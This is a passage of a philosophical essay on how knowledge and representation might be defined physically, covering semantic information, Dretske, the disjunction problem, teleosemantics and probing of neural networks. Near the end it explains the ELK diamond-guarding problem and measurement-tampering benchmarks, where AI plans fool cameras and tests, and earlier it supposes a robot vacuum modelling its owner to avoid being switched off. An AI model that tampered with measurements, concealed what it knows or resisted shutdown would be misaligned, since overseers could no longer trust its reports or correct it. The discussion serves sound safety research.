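This works better than the survival criterion for a protein sequence that would let doctors cure cancer, or for the weights of a neural network that influences many people. It might also count a map on a sunken ship as containing some knowledge, if someone had a reasonable chance of recovering it.

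The measure scores some information too highly, however, because information can affect the future just by remaining where it is. Suppose a data recorder stores a single bit, a 1, and scrambling flips it to 0. Even if nothing else changes, the sets of final states with and without scrambling don't overlap, so D is 1 bit and the causal leverage density is 1. A bit that started a war would score no higher, since D can't exceed 1 bit. The density can exceed 1 only if you scramble less than one bit, although Bartlett describes it as having no upper limit.

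You could exclude the recorder by comparing only what happens outside it, but D would still count every difference in the surroundings equally, whether it was a cure for cancer or a slightly different pattern of heat in the air. To separate important differences from trivial ones, you would have to group the final states. Your choice of groups would then largely determine which differences matter, as survival did in the original definition.

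### How the choices affect the result

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the amount of semantic information depends on the division between system and environment, the timescale and the starting distribution. The birds' memories have little value over an hour, because a bird can go without food for that long, and none over two centuries, because every bird will be dead by then whether or not you move it.

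The division between system and environment matters because different parts of the world need different information to stay in existence. A thermostat doesn't fall apart if you connect it to the wrong room, so by itself it has almost no semantic information about the temperature. But if the system is a whole house, including the pipes, a thermostat that responded to another house's temperature might let the pipes freeze and burst. In the model planet with daisies, Sowinski and colleagues count 14 ways to divide the four variables between agent and environment.

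The effect of scrambling depends on the starting distribution. In the hurricane example, every place has warm water. If the distribution also included places with cold water and no hurricanes at first, scrambling would put some hurricanes over cold water, where they would soon weaken. Hurricanes would then seem to need information about sea temperature.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices objectively by searching for the ones that give the most semantic information. They also suggest that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it is an autonomous agent, so the same search could find agents automatically, which would be very useful to Flint's tester.

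But such a search would also favour unusual cases in which a thing's survival happens to depend on fitting its surroundings. For example, boulders on a steep slope might each rest in a hollow that matches their shape. If you swapped the boulders, many would roll down and shatter. Each boulder's shape therefore carries information about its hollow that helps the boulder survive, but hardly anyone would say the boulder knows its hollow's shape.

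You also have to choose how to measure viability. Negative entropy applies to everything, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. A trap that killed every agent and froze its body in exactly the same position would give the highest possible viability by this measure. You could instead use the probability of being in a living state, but listing the living states of even a bacterium is extremely difficult.

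In their 2018 paper, Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend survival as a less arbitrary standard than most because nearly every goal requires the system to survive, and they suggest that it may eventually be possible to derive a viability function from the states in which a system tends to settle. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, go further and describe the function as a property that emerges from the system's own dynamics.

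### Knowledge that does not help its owner survive

Even with the best choices, the definition excludes a great deal of knowledge. Measuring the distance to a remote galaxy probably won't help an astronomer live longer. The woman who remembers her grandfather's whisper doesn't need the memory to stay alive. If scrambling this information leaves viability unchanged, it doesn't count as semantic information.

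The definition can also exclude useful knowledge if a person has more of it than they need. Suppose you know about two equally good sources of food and have time to reach only one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that either piece of information is enough, so there are two equally good ways to scramble as much information as possible while keeping what you need. Each preserves your information about one source and destroys your information about the other. The amount of semantic information is the same either way, but nothing determines which source it is about, even though you know about both.

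An unread encyclopaedia scores zero because its paper lasts just as long whatever is printed on it. The data recorder and the map on the sunken ship score zero for the same reason. A chess program that does nothing to maintain itself also scores zero, however well it plays. The measure therefore excludes the recorder, as Flint wanted, but it also excludes the map and the program.

A chart that a crew uses might score above zero because its accuracy helps to preserve it. If sailors look after accurate charts and throw away misleading ones, charts swapped between ships on different coasts would not last as long. The chart would then have semantic information about the coast, but its usefulness to the crew would count only indirectly, by leading them to keep it.

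If the robot vacuum cleaner uses a model of its owner's psychology to avoid being switched off, scrambling the model would make the robot less likely to keep running, so the model would count as semantic information. But if the owner has no plans to switch it off during the period the tester considers, the same model would not count. A machine could therefore spend years building a detailed understanding of people and have no semantic information under this definition until it needed that understanding to keep running.

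## Reliable indicators and the possibility of error

A machine can contain states that depend reliably on facts about people long before it has any use for those facts. Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines knowledge by this kind of dependence. The definition doesn't require knowledge to aid survival or guide action, though in 1988 Dretske made control over action central to his account of belief.

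The theory starts with what a single signal reveals about a single fact. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1 and P(s is F, given k alone) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows about s. Suppose a fuel gauge can read a quarter full only when there is fuel in the tank. That reading then carries the information that there is fuel. If the needle sometimes sticks there when the tank is empty, the reading doesn't carry this information, even on days when there is plenty of fuel.

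Unlike mutual information, this definition links a particular signal to a particular fact. It also excludes coincidences. A thermometer in your living room carries no information about a neighbour's living room that happens to be equally warm, because it would read the same if the neighbour's room were colder.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1, however strict that may seem, because with a lower threshold a signal could carry the information that each of two things is true without carrying the information that both are. Suppose 0.9 were enough and an instrument's reading made the probability of rain 0.91 and the probability of wind 0.91. The reading would carry the information that it is raining and the information that it is windy. But if rain and wind are independent given the reading, the probability of both is only about 0.83, so the reading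 would not carry the information that it is raining and windy.

Information would also be lost as it passed from one signal to the next. If a radio message makes it 91 per cent probable that a lookout saw smoke, and smoke makes a fire 91 per cent probable, the message may make a fire only 83 per cent probable. If 91 per cent were enough to carry information but 83 per cent were not, each step would carry information about the step before, but the message would carry none about the fire. Dretske requires that a perfect copy of a copy carry whatever information the original carried, and calls this the xerox principle.

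No lower threshold seems right for knowledge either. If you draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red until you look. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, you don't know that your ticket will lose.

In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes called the requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. An obvious worry is that under this requirement we would hardly know anything, because the light reaching our eyes is always slightly ambiguous. Dretske avoids this problem by giving a probability of zero to the abnormal conditions we ignore when we rely on a gauge.

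### Belief that information causes

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. Suppose your friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend is at the door, you know it. But if any knock would have convinced you, then the pattern, which carried the information, did not cause your belief, and you don't know that your friend is there.

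Jaeger (2004) calls this one of the most influential externalist theories of knowledge. In such theories, a believer can be unaware of what turns their belief into knowledge. A frog or a dog can therefore know things without having reasons to believe them. The definition also explains why the thirsty travellers who saw a mirage did not know there was water under the rock. The mirage would have looked the same without the water, so no information about the water caused their belief.

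The definition can be very strict. Under it, seeing Jimmy walk through the door isn't enough for you to know that he is home if it could have been his twin brother, even if the brother hardly ever comes home at that hour.

In another case, the definition may be too generous. Floridi (2012), in *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, imagines an Oracle who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin, which always gives the right answer. A Scribe writes the answers down. If the coin's behaviour depends lawfully on the facts, the definition counts the Scribe's beliefs as knowledge, because information causes them. Floridi denies that the Scribe knows anything in this way, because the answers are not connected to one another. To know something, the Scribe would have to be able to place it in a network of questions and answers that accounts for it.

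That requirement seems too strong. Most people can't explain how a thermometer works, yet they know the temperature when they read one. The Scribe doesn't know why Germany is in Europe, but it is hard to deny that he knows it is there.

### Digital form and the loss of information

Dretske's theory also explains what the security guard gained by recognising a burglar on a tape. In the chapter *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) uses "digital" in an unusual sense. A signal carries a fact in digital form if that fact is the most specific thing the signal reveals about its source. It carries every less specific fact in analog form. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form, while a photograph carries it in analog form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the cup's shape.

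In Dretske's example, a speedometer with 100 equally likely readings feeds a device that plays one of four tones to indicate which gear a learner driver should use. The third tone sounds between 25 and 49 miles per hour. The speedometer carries about 6.6 bits about the speed, while the third tone carries 2 bits. The average over all four tones is about 1.7 bits. The device discards the rest of the speedometer's information, so it treats 32 and 43 miles per hour as the same, which is a simple form of classification.

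Dretske holds that all recognition involves losing information in this way. A child with sharp eyes may receive more information from a daffodil than a short-sighted teacher does, but only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. The child needs to learn to extract that one fact from everything she already sees.

This is the best explanation so far of why a data recorder does not know what it has recorded. Dretske accepts that the guard loses information by recognising the burglar, but argues that nobody can form a belief about who the burglar is without losing some. The gear device also discards information, but Dretske doesn't credit it with beliefs, partly because it cannot learn to classify speeds differently.

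### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Unlike beliefs, information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. If a tank has no fuel, nothing can carry the information that it does. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes from this that misrepresentation would be impossible if a state could represent a fact only by carrying information about it.

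Suppose an animal has a brain state, H, that becomes active whenever the animal sees a horse. On dark nights, H also becomes active when the animal sees a cow. We would naturally say that H means "horse" and that the animal sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse.

Now suppose that horses cause 95 of every 100 activations and cows on dark nights cause the other five. Given H, the probability of a horse is 0.95, so H does not carry the information that there is a horse. The probability that there is either a horse or a cow on a dark night is 1, so H does carry that information. If H means whatever it carries information about, it is right all 100 times, including the five caused by cows. If sheep in fog also activated H, those activations wouldn't be mistakes either, because H would then mean "horse, or cow on a dark night, or sheep in fog". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after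 the "or" in H's supposed meaning.

Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would let H carry the information "horse" and still be wrong five times in 100. But "horse or cow" is even more probable, and the threshold gives no reason to prefer the narrower meaning. Some states are also wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that prey may often mistake harmless things for predators, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. If only one alarm in ten involves a predator, the probability of a predator given the alarm is 0.1, yet the alarm still seems to be about predators.

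### What the state learned to indicate

Dretske allows for error by distinguishing the information that a kind of state developed to carry from the information that a particular instance carries. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. It still means water if a careless mapmaker draws a lake where there is none.

Learning determines what a brain state represents, as the mapmaker's convention does for a symbol on a map. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's answers, until some state in the child's brain responds to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief.

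The same account could apply to H if a trainer showed the animal only horses while H was developing. H's later responses to cows would then count as mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends. Even during training, a cow on a dark night would have triggered H if the trainer had shown the animal one. Dretske can't easily dismiss this possibility, because the information in a signal depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. He could treat the trainer's choice of examples as a fixed condition, but H's meaning would then depend on what we decide to hold fixed.

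Dretske's own test for what a child has learned makes the problem worse. All water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who has learned to recognise water has also been responding to things that contain oxygen. To show that the child's concept is not "contains oxygen", Dretske suggests testing the child with rust and air, which also contain oxygen. The child doesn't call them water. But if you test the animal with cows on dark nights, it does respond, which suggests that H means something like "horse-shaped thing".

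### One link that depends on another

Fodor tried to solve the problem without using history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates his theory of asymmetric dependence to his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* and a refined version to 1990. Horses and cows both trigger H, but cows do so only because they look like horses in the dark. If horses didn't trigger H, cows wouldn't either. But if better night vision stopped cows from triggering H, horses would still trigger it. The link from cows to H depends on the link from horses to H and not the reverse, so according to the theory, H means "horse".

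This would suit someone testing an unlabelled region, because the dependence is a fact about what would happen if you changed the system. The tester wouldn't need to know how the region came about.

The result depends on how you break the link from horses to H, though. Suppose you cover every horse with a large box. Horses no longer trigger H, but cows on dark nights still do, because nothing has changed in the animal that has H, so the cow link doesn't depend on the horse link. If you instead change the animal so that it stops responding to the outline of a horse, both links fail for the same reason, which suggests that both depend on the link from the outline to H. H might therefore mean the outline and not the horse, which raises the separate question of which of its causes, near or distant, a state represents.

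Fodor also changed his own explanation of how the theory avoids the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that he gave one account in 1987 and another in 1990.

### Selected functions and the frog

A third answer uses biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that fails to pump still has this function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that the content of a mental state depends at least partly on such functions.

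Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed two of the best-known versions of teleosemantics. On this view, if natural selection gave a state the function of indicating horses, the state misrepresents when a cow triggers it. How often this happens doesn't matter, so a prey animal's alarm can be about predators even if most alarms are false.

The theory also gives the right result for tree rings. Trees sometimes grow two rings in a single year, and a forester who counts both will overestimate the tree's age. But the tree has not made a mistake, because selection never favoured rings for recording years.

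The theory becomes uncertain in the case of a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its ancestors' ponds these were usually flies, but the frog also snaps at a pellet flicked past it. That looks like a mistake if the function of the frog's eye is to detect flies, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, selection may have favoured the eye for locating black dots, which fed the frog because flies look like black dots. If flies and dots always went together, every snap that favoured a fly detector also favoured a dot detector, so selection gives no reason to prefer one description of the function.

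Millikan holds that what the frog represents depends on what must be true for the snap to benefit the frog. The target must be food, so the frog misrepresents the pellet. Neander holds that what the frog represents depends instead on which features its visual system has the function of responding to. Those features are being small, dark and moving, and the pellet has all of them, so the frog represents it correctly. The frog would misrepresent only if its visual system malfunctioned, for example if a damaged nerve made the system respond when nothing was there.

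PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* identifies this indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories. Both versions make progress by allowing for error, but they differ on whether the cow is a case of it. H's response to a cow in the dark is a mistake if H's function is to help the animal deal with horses, but not if its function is to respond to a certain outline and the cow presents that outline.

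### Swampman

The theory's reliance on history produces a different counterexample. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson forms. This duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks exactly like Davidson but has no history of evolution or learning. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, teleosemantics implies that his mental states have no content or that he has no mental states at all, except perhaps conscious experiences. In the author's informal survey, this was the most important reason colleagues who wanted a naturalistic theory of the mind did not accept teleosemantics.

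Swampman is extremely unlikely, but less bizarre cases cause similar trouble. If a mutation gives one animal a new state that detects a predator, selection has not yet favoured that state, so it can't have a selected function. The state would acquire one only in the animal's descendants, even if it worked in exactly the same way in the first animal.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an internet forum discussion, considers a version of teleosemantics that would give Swampman's thoughts meaning. On this version, his thoughts match the world so well that it helps to think of them as optimised to do so, just as it helps to explain a grandmaster's chess moves by a desire to win. A critic replies that nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts. If it is enough to describe them as though something had, history no longer determines content, and the theory is no longer teleosemantics.

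A tester who doesn't know a region's history faces the same choice. A robot vacuum cleaner that assembled itself by accident would predict its owner's movements as well as one that learned them, and the owner would have the same reason to worry. The machine's present structure is enough to predict what it will do next. But that structure doesn't always determine which responses are mistakes, so philosophers turned to history.

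### Testing for error in a neural network

Researchers can change a neural network's internal states and observe the effects. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes that a network's activations represent a property of its input if they carry information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The paper offers a test for each condition, using probes in place of the later parts of the network that take the activations as input.

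The activations pass the test for information if a probe can predict the property from them on new inputs. The test for use removes this information, as in the experiments with brackets, while barely changing how well probes can predict other properties. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in the way that losing this information would predict. Suppose a language model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should bring both close to 50 per cent. If the model switched to "was" instead, that would not be evidence that it had been using the information.

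To test for misrepresentation, you choose an input on which the network failed and alter the activations so that the probes' predictions move towards the truth. If misrepresentation caused the failure, the output should improve. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the result supports the suspicion. The test distinguishes a network that has the part of speech wrong from one that has no information about parts of speech.

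Nobody can carry out these tests perfectly, because there are too many possible probes and too many other properties to hold constant. Harding recommends training several probes and comparing their results with those of random changes of the same size.

A deeper limitation is that the researcher supplies the standard of correctness. Suppose a network that sorts photographs labels cows in the dark as horses. If the task is to identify the species, changing the probes' readings from "horse" to "cow" improves the output, so the network was misrepresenting the cows. If the task is to separate horses and dark cows from everything else, the network made no mistake. Harding makes representation relative to a chosen task to avoid settling where a representation's meaning comes from. That is reasonable for explaining a particular failure, but it assumes an answer to the disjunction problem.

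*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions similar to Harding's for information and use but leaves out the one for misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The 2025 paper objects that a mostly inaccurate representation can still make a system reliably successful at a particular task, so neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure on its own.

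A sailor can navigate well with a model in which the stars circle the Earth, which is a good objection to using success as proof of accuracy. But to call that model inaccurate, we must already have some idea of what it represents as true. A theory of what a representation means therefore has to allow for errors, even though a test for representation may not need a separate check for them.

### Whether training can fix a function

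Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a network's states a function, in which case the researcher may not have to choose the standard. They consider large language models, which learn from text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). On their account, an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has the right history of selection or learning.

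The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A language model similarly gets information about uranium through the people who wrote its training text.

The right history is harder to find, because a model that only predicts text succeeds or fails according to which token comes next, regardless of the facts about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the language model the function of producing true statements. When it produces a false one, it fails at that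 function and misrepresents the world.

They also suggest that examples in a prompt can provide a temporary function. If a prompt pairs colour words with numerical codes for the colours, a model can learn to give codes for other colours. The colours themselves determine whether its answers are correct, even though its weights don't change and it keeps nothing it has learned.

In a 2026 post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière put the argument in terms of internal states, which persist through training because the information they carry helps the model give accurate answers. They argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in formal domains. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game has to track the pieces, so a state that puts a piece on the wrong square can misrepresent the board.

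The frog's problem also arises when people grade a model's answers, because graders usually believe what is true. Suppose graders compare a true answer with a false one 1,000 times. They prefer the true answer 970 times, and in the other 30 cases they prefer a false answer that they believe. A state that tracked the truth would have earned the reward 970 times, while one that tracked the graders' beliefs would have earned it every time. If a state's function is whatever training rewarded, then tracking the graders' beliefs is the better candidate for that function, and a model that repeats an error the graders share would be functioning correctly.

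This is worse than the frog's case, where nothing distinguished flies from dots. Here the two possibilities diverged, and training favoured the wrong one. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the graders had instructions to reward truthfulness. But the function would then depend on what the people who wrote the instructions wanted, and a physical definition is supposed to explain such mental states without assuming them.

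Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how a representation connects to the world, not to other representations, but thinks the problem is still unsolved. A commenter on the 2026 post noted that engineers also choose the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because they guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that the controller's states have content, because they don't claim that content is enough for understanding or a mind. In the 2023 paper they add that it is probably not enough for knowledge either.

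They also raise the possibility that a network's states have content that doesn't match any human concept. A state that researchers label "horse", and that seems to go wrong on dark cows, might correctly track some category that nobody has named. Evidence that the network's response to these cows led to worse results in training would count against this, but a list of the inputs that activate the state can't show whether the response is an error.

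### Why a definition of knowledge needs room for falsehood

A definition of knowledge has to allow for false states, even though nobody can know something false. If a state meant whatever caused it, H would always be right, and so would every mark that light has left on a rock. Learning that such a state was accurate would tell you only that something had caused it. For H to mean that there is a horse, it must be possible for H to be active when there is no horse.

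Suppose a robot arm is connected to the dial that always points three places too far, and reaches for whichever place the dial shows. The arm misses every time because the robot is mistaken about where the object is. Yet under a definition that included only information, the robot would have perfect knowledge of the object's location.

People who want to test AI systems also need this distinction. Suppose a model's output falsely states that nobody has tampered with a camera. The model's internal state about the camera may also be false, or it may correctly represent the tampering despite the false output. Testers can look for this difference only if the internal state can be false.

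Dretske's theory suggests how to combine the two requirements. One part of the definition determines what a state means, even when it is false. Another part says that the state amounts to knowledge on a given occasion if the right information caused it. The state doesn't have to be infallible to count as knowledge. A gullible man may believe you if you tell him there are elephants in his garden, but he still knows they are there when he sees them.

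If H does mean "horse", the animal can know by day that a horse is in front of it, because in good light only a horse triggers H. When a real horse triggers H on a dark night, the animal has a true belief but not knowledge, because a cow would have triggered H too.

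## Whether a state is about the object or the sensor

When a horse stands in good light, H becomes active because light from the horse forms a horse-shaped image in the animal's eye. H depends on both the horse and the image, so it could be about either. Philosophers call the horse the distal cause and the image the proximal cause. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates this problem from disputes such as whether a frog represents flies or black dots. Both sides of that dispute agree that the frog represents something in front of it. The problem here is why the frog's state should be about anything outside the frog rather than about its own retina.

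McCarthy's example of a child who holds a candle under a thermostat raises the same problem. The candle has caused an error if the thermostat's switch represents the temperature of the room, but not if it represents the temperature of the air beside the metal strip, because that air is hot.

### Why the nearest link carries the most information

Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm. The air beside the strip matches the room nine times in ten, because sunlight or a draught sometimes interferes. The curvature of the strip matches that air nine times in ten, the switch matches the curvature nine times in ten, and all the errors are independent. The switch matches the air if the last two links both work or both fail, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

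| Link | Probability that the switch matches it | Mutual information with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the strip | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| Air beside the strip | 0.82 | 0.32 bits |
| Temperature of the room | 0.756 | 0.20 bits |

Better parts would raise all three amounts but could not reverse their order, because the data-processing inequality applies to every chain in which each link depends only on the one before. With perfect parts, all three would be 1 bit. So if a state is about whatever it has the most information about, the switch's state is about the strip, or at best the strip and the room tie.

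Dretske's stricter notion of information doesn't help. If every link is perfect, the switch indicates the temperatures of the room and the air and the curvature of the strip. If only the last link is perfect, it indicates the curvature alone. In this chain it can never indicate the temperature of the room without also indicating the curvature. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer informational theories, designed with cognitive science in mind, still pick the wrong link in the causal chain as what a state represents.

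### Bacteria that follow the magnetic field

Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains that the field lines slope into the ground, so swimming along them takes the bacteria down towards the mud. The water there has little oxygen, which suits bacteria that oxygen would harm.

If you hold a bar magnet so that the field points upwards, a bacterium that steers by an internal magnet will swim up into oxygen-rich water that may kill it. Papineau writes in *Teleosemantics* that every representation divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that wouldn't. We can divide them in at least two ways for the bacterium. Its magnet is right if it represents the direction of the local field, but wrong if it represents the direction of oxygen-poor water.

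Biological function doesn't settle whether the state of the magnets is about oxygen-poor water or the local magnetic field. The magnets helped earlier bacteria survive by lining up with the field, which led the bacteria to oxygen-poor water. Neander accepted that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another was selected for doing both. According to Garson, Dretske admitted in 1986 that an organism with only one way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

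Neander proposed a rule for deciding whether a state is about the object or the sensor. Under this rule, a toad's state is about the worm rather than the worm's image on its retina, because the image carries information about the worm but the worm does not carry information about the image. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the rule needs a directional notion of information.

The rule can also make a state about a cause that is too remote. The philosopher Peter Schulte imagined insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to catch only the red ones because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so under the rule the toad's state is about potassium, although Neander wanted such states to represent only surface properties. In the bacterium's case, the rule can't make the state about oxygen-poor water, because for Neander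 responding to something means being caused by it, and oxygen-poor water does not cause the magnetic field.

### Several routes to the same object

Dretske thought that an organism with two ways of detecting an object was in a better position to have a state about the object itself. Suppose a kangaroo rat has a state that becomes active when the rat sees or hears a rattlesnake. On his view, the state is about the snake rather than the image or the sound, because either one activates it and both come from the snake.

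The arithmetic supports Dretske here. Suppose a thermostat has three thermometers in different parts of a room, each right nine times in ten, with independent errors, and the switch follows the majority. The switch then matches the room 97.2 per cent of the time, but matches any one thermometer only 91 per cent of the time. It now has more information about the room (0.82 bits) than about any one thermometer (0.56 bits), even though the room is further back in the causal chain.

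Engineers use second routes for a similar reason. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, tested a method for telling whether an odd reading comes from a real change, a failing instrument or corrupted data. With a single channel, the method attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the instrument. With a second channel, it correctly attributed 99.0 per cent of all detected events, up from 91.2 per cent.

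However, the switch has a full bit of information about the three thermometers taken together, because their readings determine its position. This raises the disjunction problem again, since you could say that the switch is about the majority of the thermometers and that the rat's state is about "a snake-like image or a snake-like sound".

Dretske replied that some animals keep adding to the list. If the rat can also learn to recognise the snake's smell, no fixed list of sights and sounds will stay correct, but "snake" will. Garson improves on this by pointing out that the rat has a mechanism whose function is to respond to whatever signs the rat has learned, and that nothing in the rat has the function of responding to a particular list. This is a good answer for animals that learn, but it doesn't help with the bacterium or with a thermostat that can't acquire a fourth thermometer.

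### Responses that stay constant while the input varies

In 2018 Schulte offered an answer based on perceptual constancy, which Tyler Burge had brought to philosophers' attention. A constancy mechanism produces the same response to an object even when the sensory input varies widely. For example, certain cells in a toad's brain respond to a worm-like object one centimetre high both when it is about 29 centimetres away and its image spans 2 degrees on the retina, and when it is less than 2 centimetres away and its image spans 32 degrees. Since no single pattern on the retina is present every time, Schulte concluded that the cells have the function of responding to the object.

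Garson objects that this is Dretske's argument about several routes, arbitrarily restricted to routes within a single sense. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, raises a more damaging objection based on how constancy mechanisms work.

Suppose a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey surface beside it reflects half. In light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. If the light dims to 3, they send 3 and 1.5, so the white surface now sends as much as the grey one did before. A simple visual system can still get the colours right by treating the brightest patch in view as white. But it is then responding to a feature of the incoming light, relative brightness, and the patch it correctly sees as white is always the brightest. If a light of 3 falls on the white surface and a light of 9 on the grey one, the eye receives 3 and 4.5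 units, and the system sees the grey surface as white.

The same objection applies to anything a system works out from its sensors. Unless the system adds noise, some feature of the input determines the result exactly. Schulte excludes features that are long lists of alternatives by requiring that a state represent its least disjunctive normal cause. Garson calls this requirement ad hoc, and it wouldn't obviously exclude "the brightest patch in view", which is not a list.

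### What the user of the state needs

Millikan's answer to the frog case, which depends on what must be true for a response to benefit the animal, also applies to the bacterium. The bacterium's swimming mechanism uses the direction of its internal magnet, and swimming that way benefits the bacterium only if the water ahead is low in oxygen. The internal magnet therefore represents oxygen-poor water, and the bar magnet causes an error. Similarly, a furnace that heats a room does its job only if the room is cold, so the candle causes an error in the thermostat.

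This gives a distal content even where there is only one route, and even where the distal thing doesn't cause the state. But the bacterium also needs the water ahead to be free of poisons, and it's unclear why the magnet doesn't represent that too. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing accounts have not solved the broader problem of indeterminate content, and develops a version of teleosemantics meant to solve it.

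A state may also have more than one user. Suppose an engineer connects a fault monitor to the thermostat, and the monitor checks the strip for wear by recording how far it bends. For the furnace, the strip's curvature would then be about the room, while for the monitor the same curvature would be about the strip. This makes content relative to a user, as the decoder-based definition made knowledge relative to a reader, though the result is not absurd.

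### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues face the same choice in their 2021 report, whose main example is a machine that guards a diamond. A predictor uses video from a camera and a possible plan of action to predict the video that would follow. A search then selects plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Such a plan might keep thieves out, or it might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. In those last two cases, the predictor can get the video right only by taking the tampering into account, so it seems to know about the tampering.

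To extract this knowledge, they consider training a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal activity. People supply the training answers for easy cases, where they can tell what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases: a "direct translator", which reads off what the predictor's activity represents about the diamond, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree only when a plan would fool the person, and the training data contain no such cases.

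Adding cameras gives the owner more ways to check on the diamond, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool every camera. The owner would also have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the machine that guards it.

Another suggestion is to have somebody tamper with the camera and then supply the true answer. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an ideally careful viewer who checks for every software fault the person could have exploited. That reporter would fail only when the machine tampered with the camera in a way no human knows about, such as through an obscure effect in transistors.

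Christiano and colleagues also tried to exploit the order in which the predictor computes things. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a false screen that later rips, the predictor can compute that the theft happens before it computes whether a viewer will notice. Penalising the reporter for waiting should therefore favour the direct translator. But suppose the thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute what the viewer will believe before it computes whether the theft takes place, and the fastest reporter would immediately report that the diamond is safe.

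The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea used a series of thefts in which the thief puts up the screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would give similar answers about the last two attempts, while a human simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". A trainer could therefore penalise sudden changes of answer between similar situations, but similarity is hard to measure. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, inserting "not" would barely change its activity but would greatly change what it represents.

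### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into an experiment. It introduced four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of one outcome. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always correct. When every measurement in an untrusted example is positive, the example is a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it did not. The task is to tell these apart without seeing the true outcomes of untrusted examples.

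| Dataset | What the measurements are | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description of a vault's contents, in a short program | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find in three checks on whether an AI made its profit target | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | Three properties of an edited text | 5,313 | 2% |
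| Function correctness | Results of tests on a program | 113,560 | 4.5% |

In one fake positive from the first dataset, a robber removes the diamond from the vault and leaves a rock of the same hardness. Other code has already changed how the vault reports its shine and its contents. In the fourth dataset, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and it passes both its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

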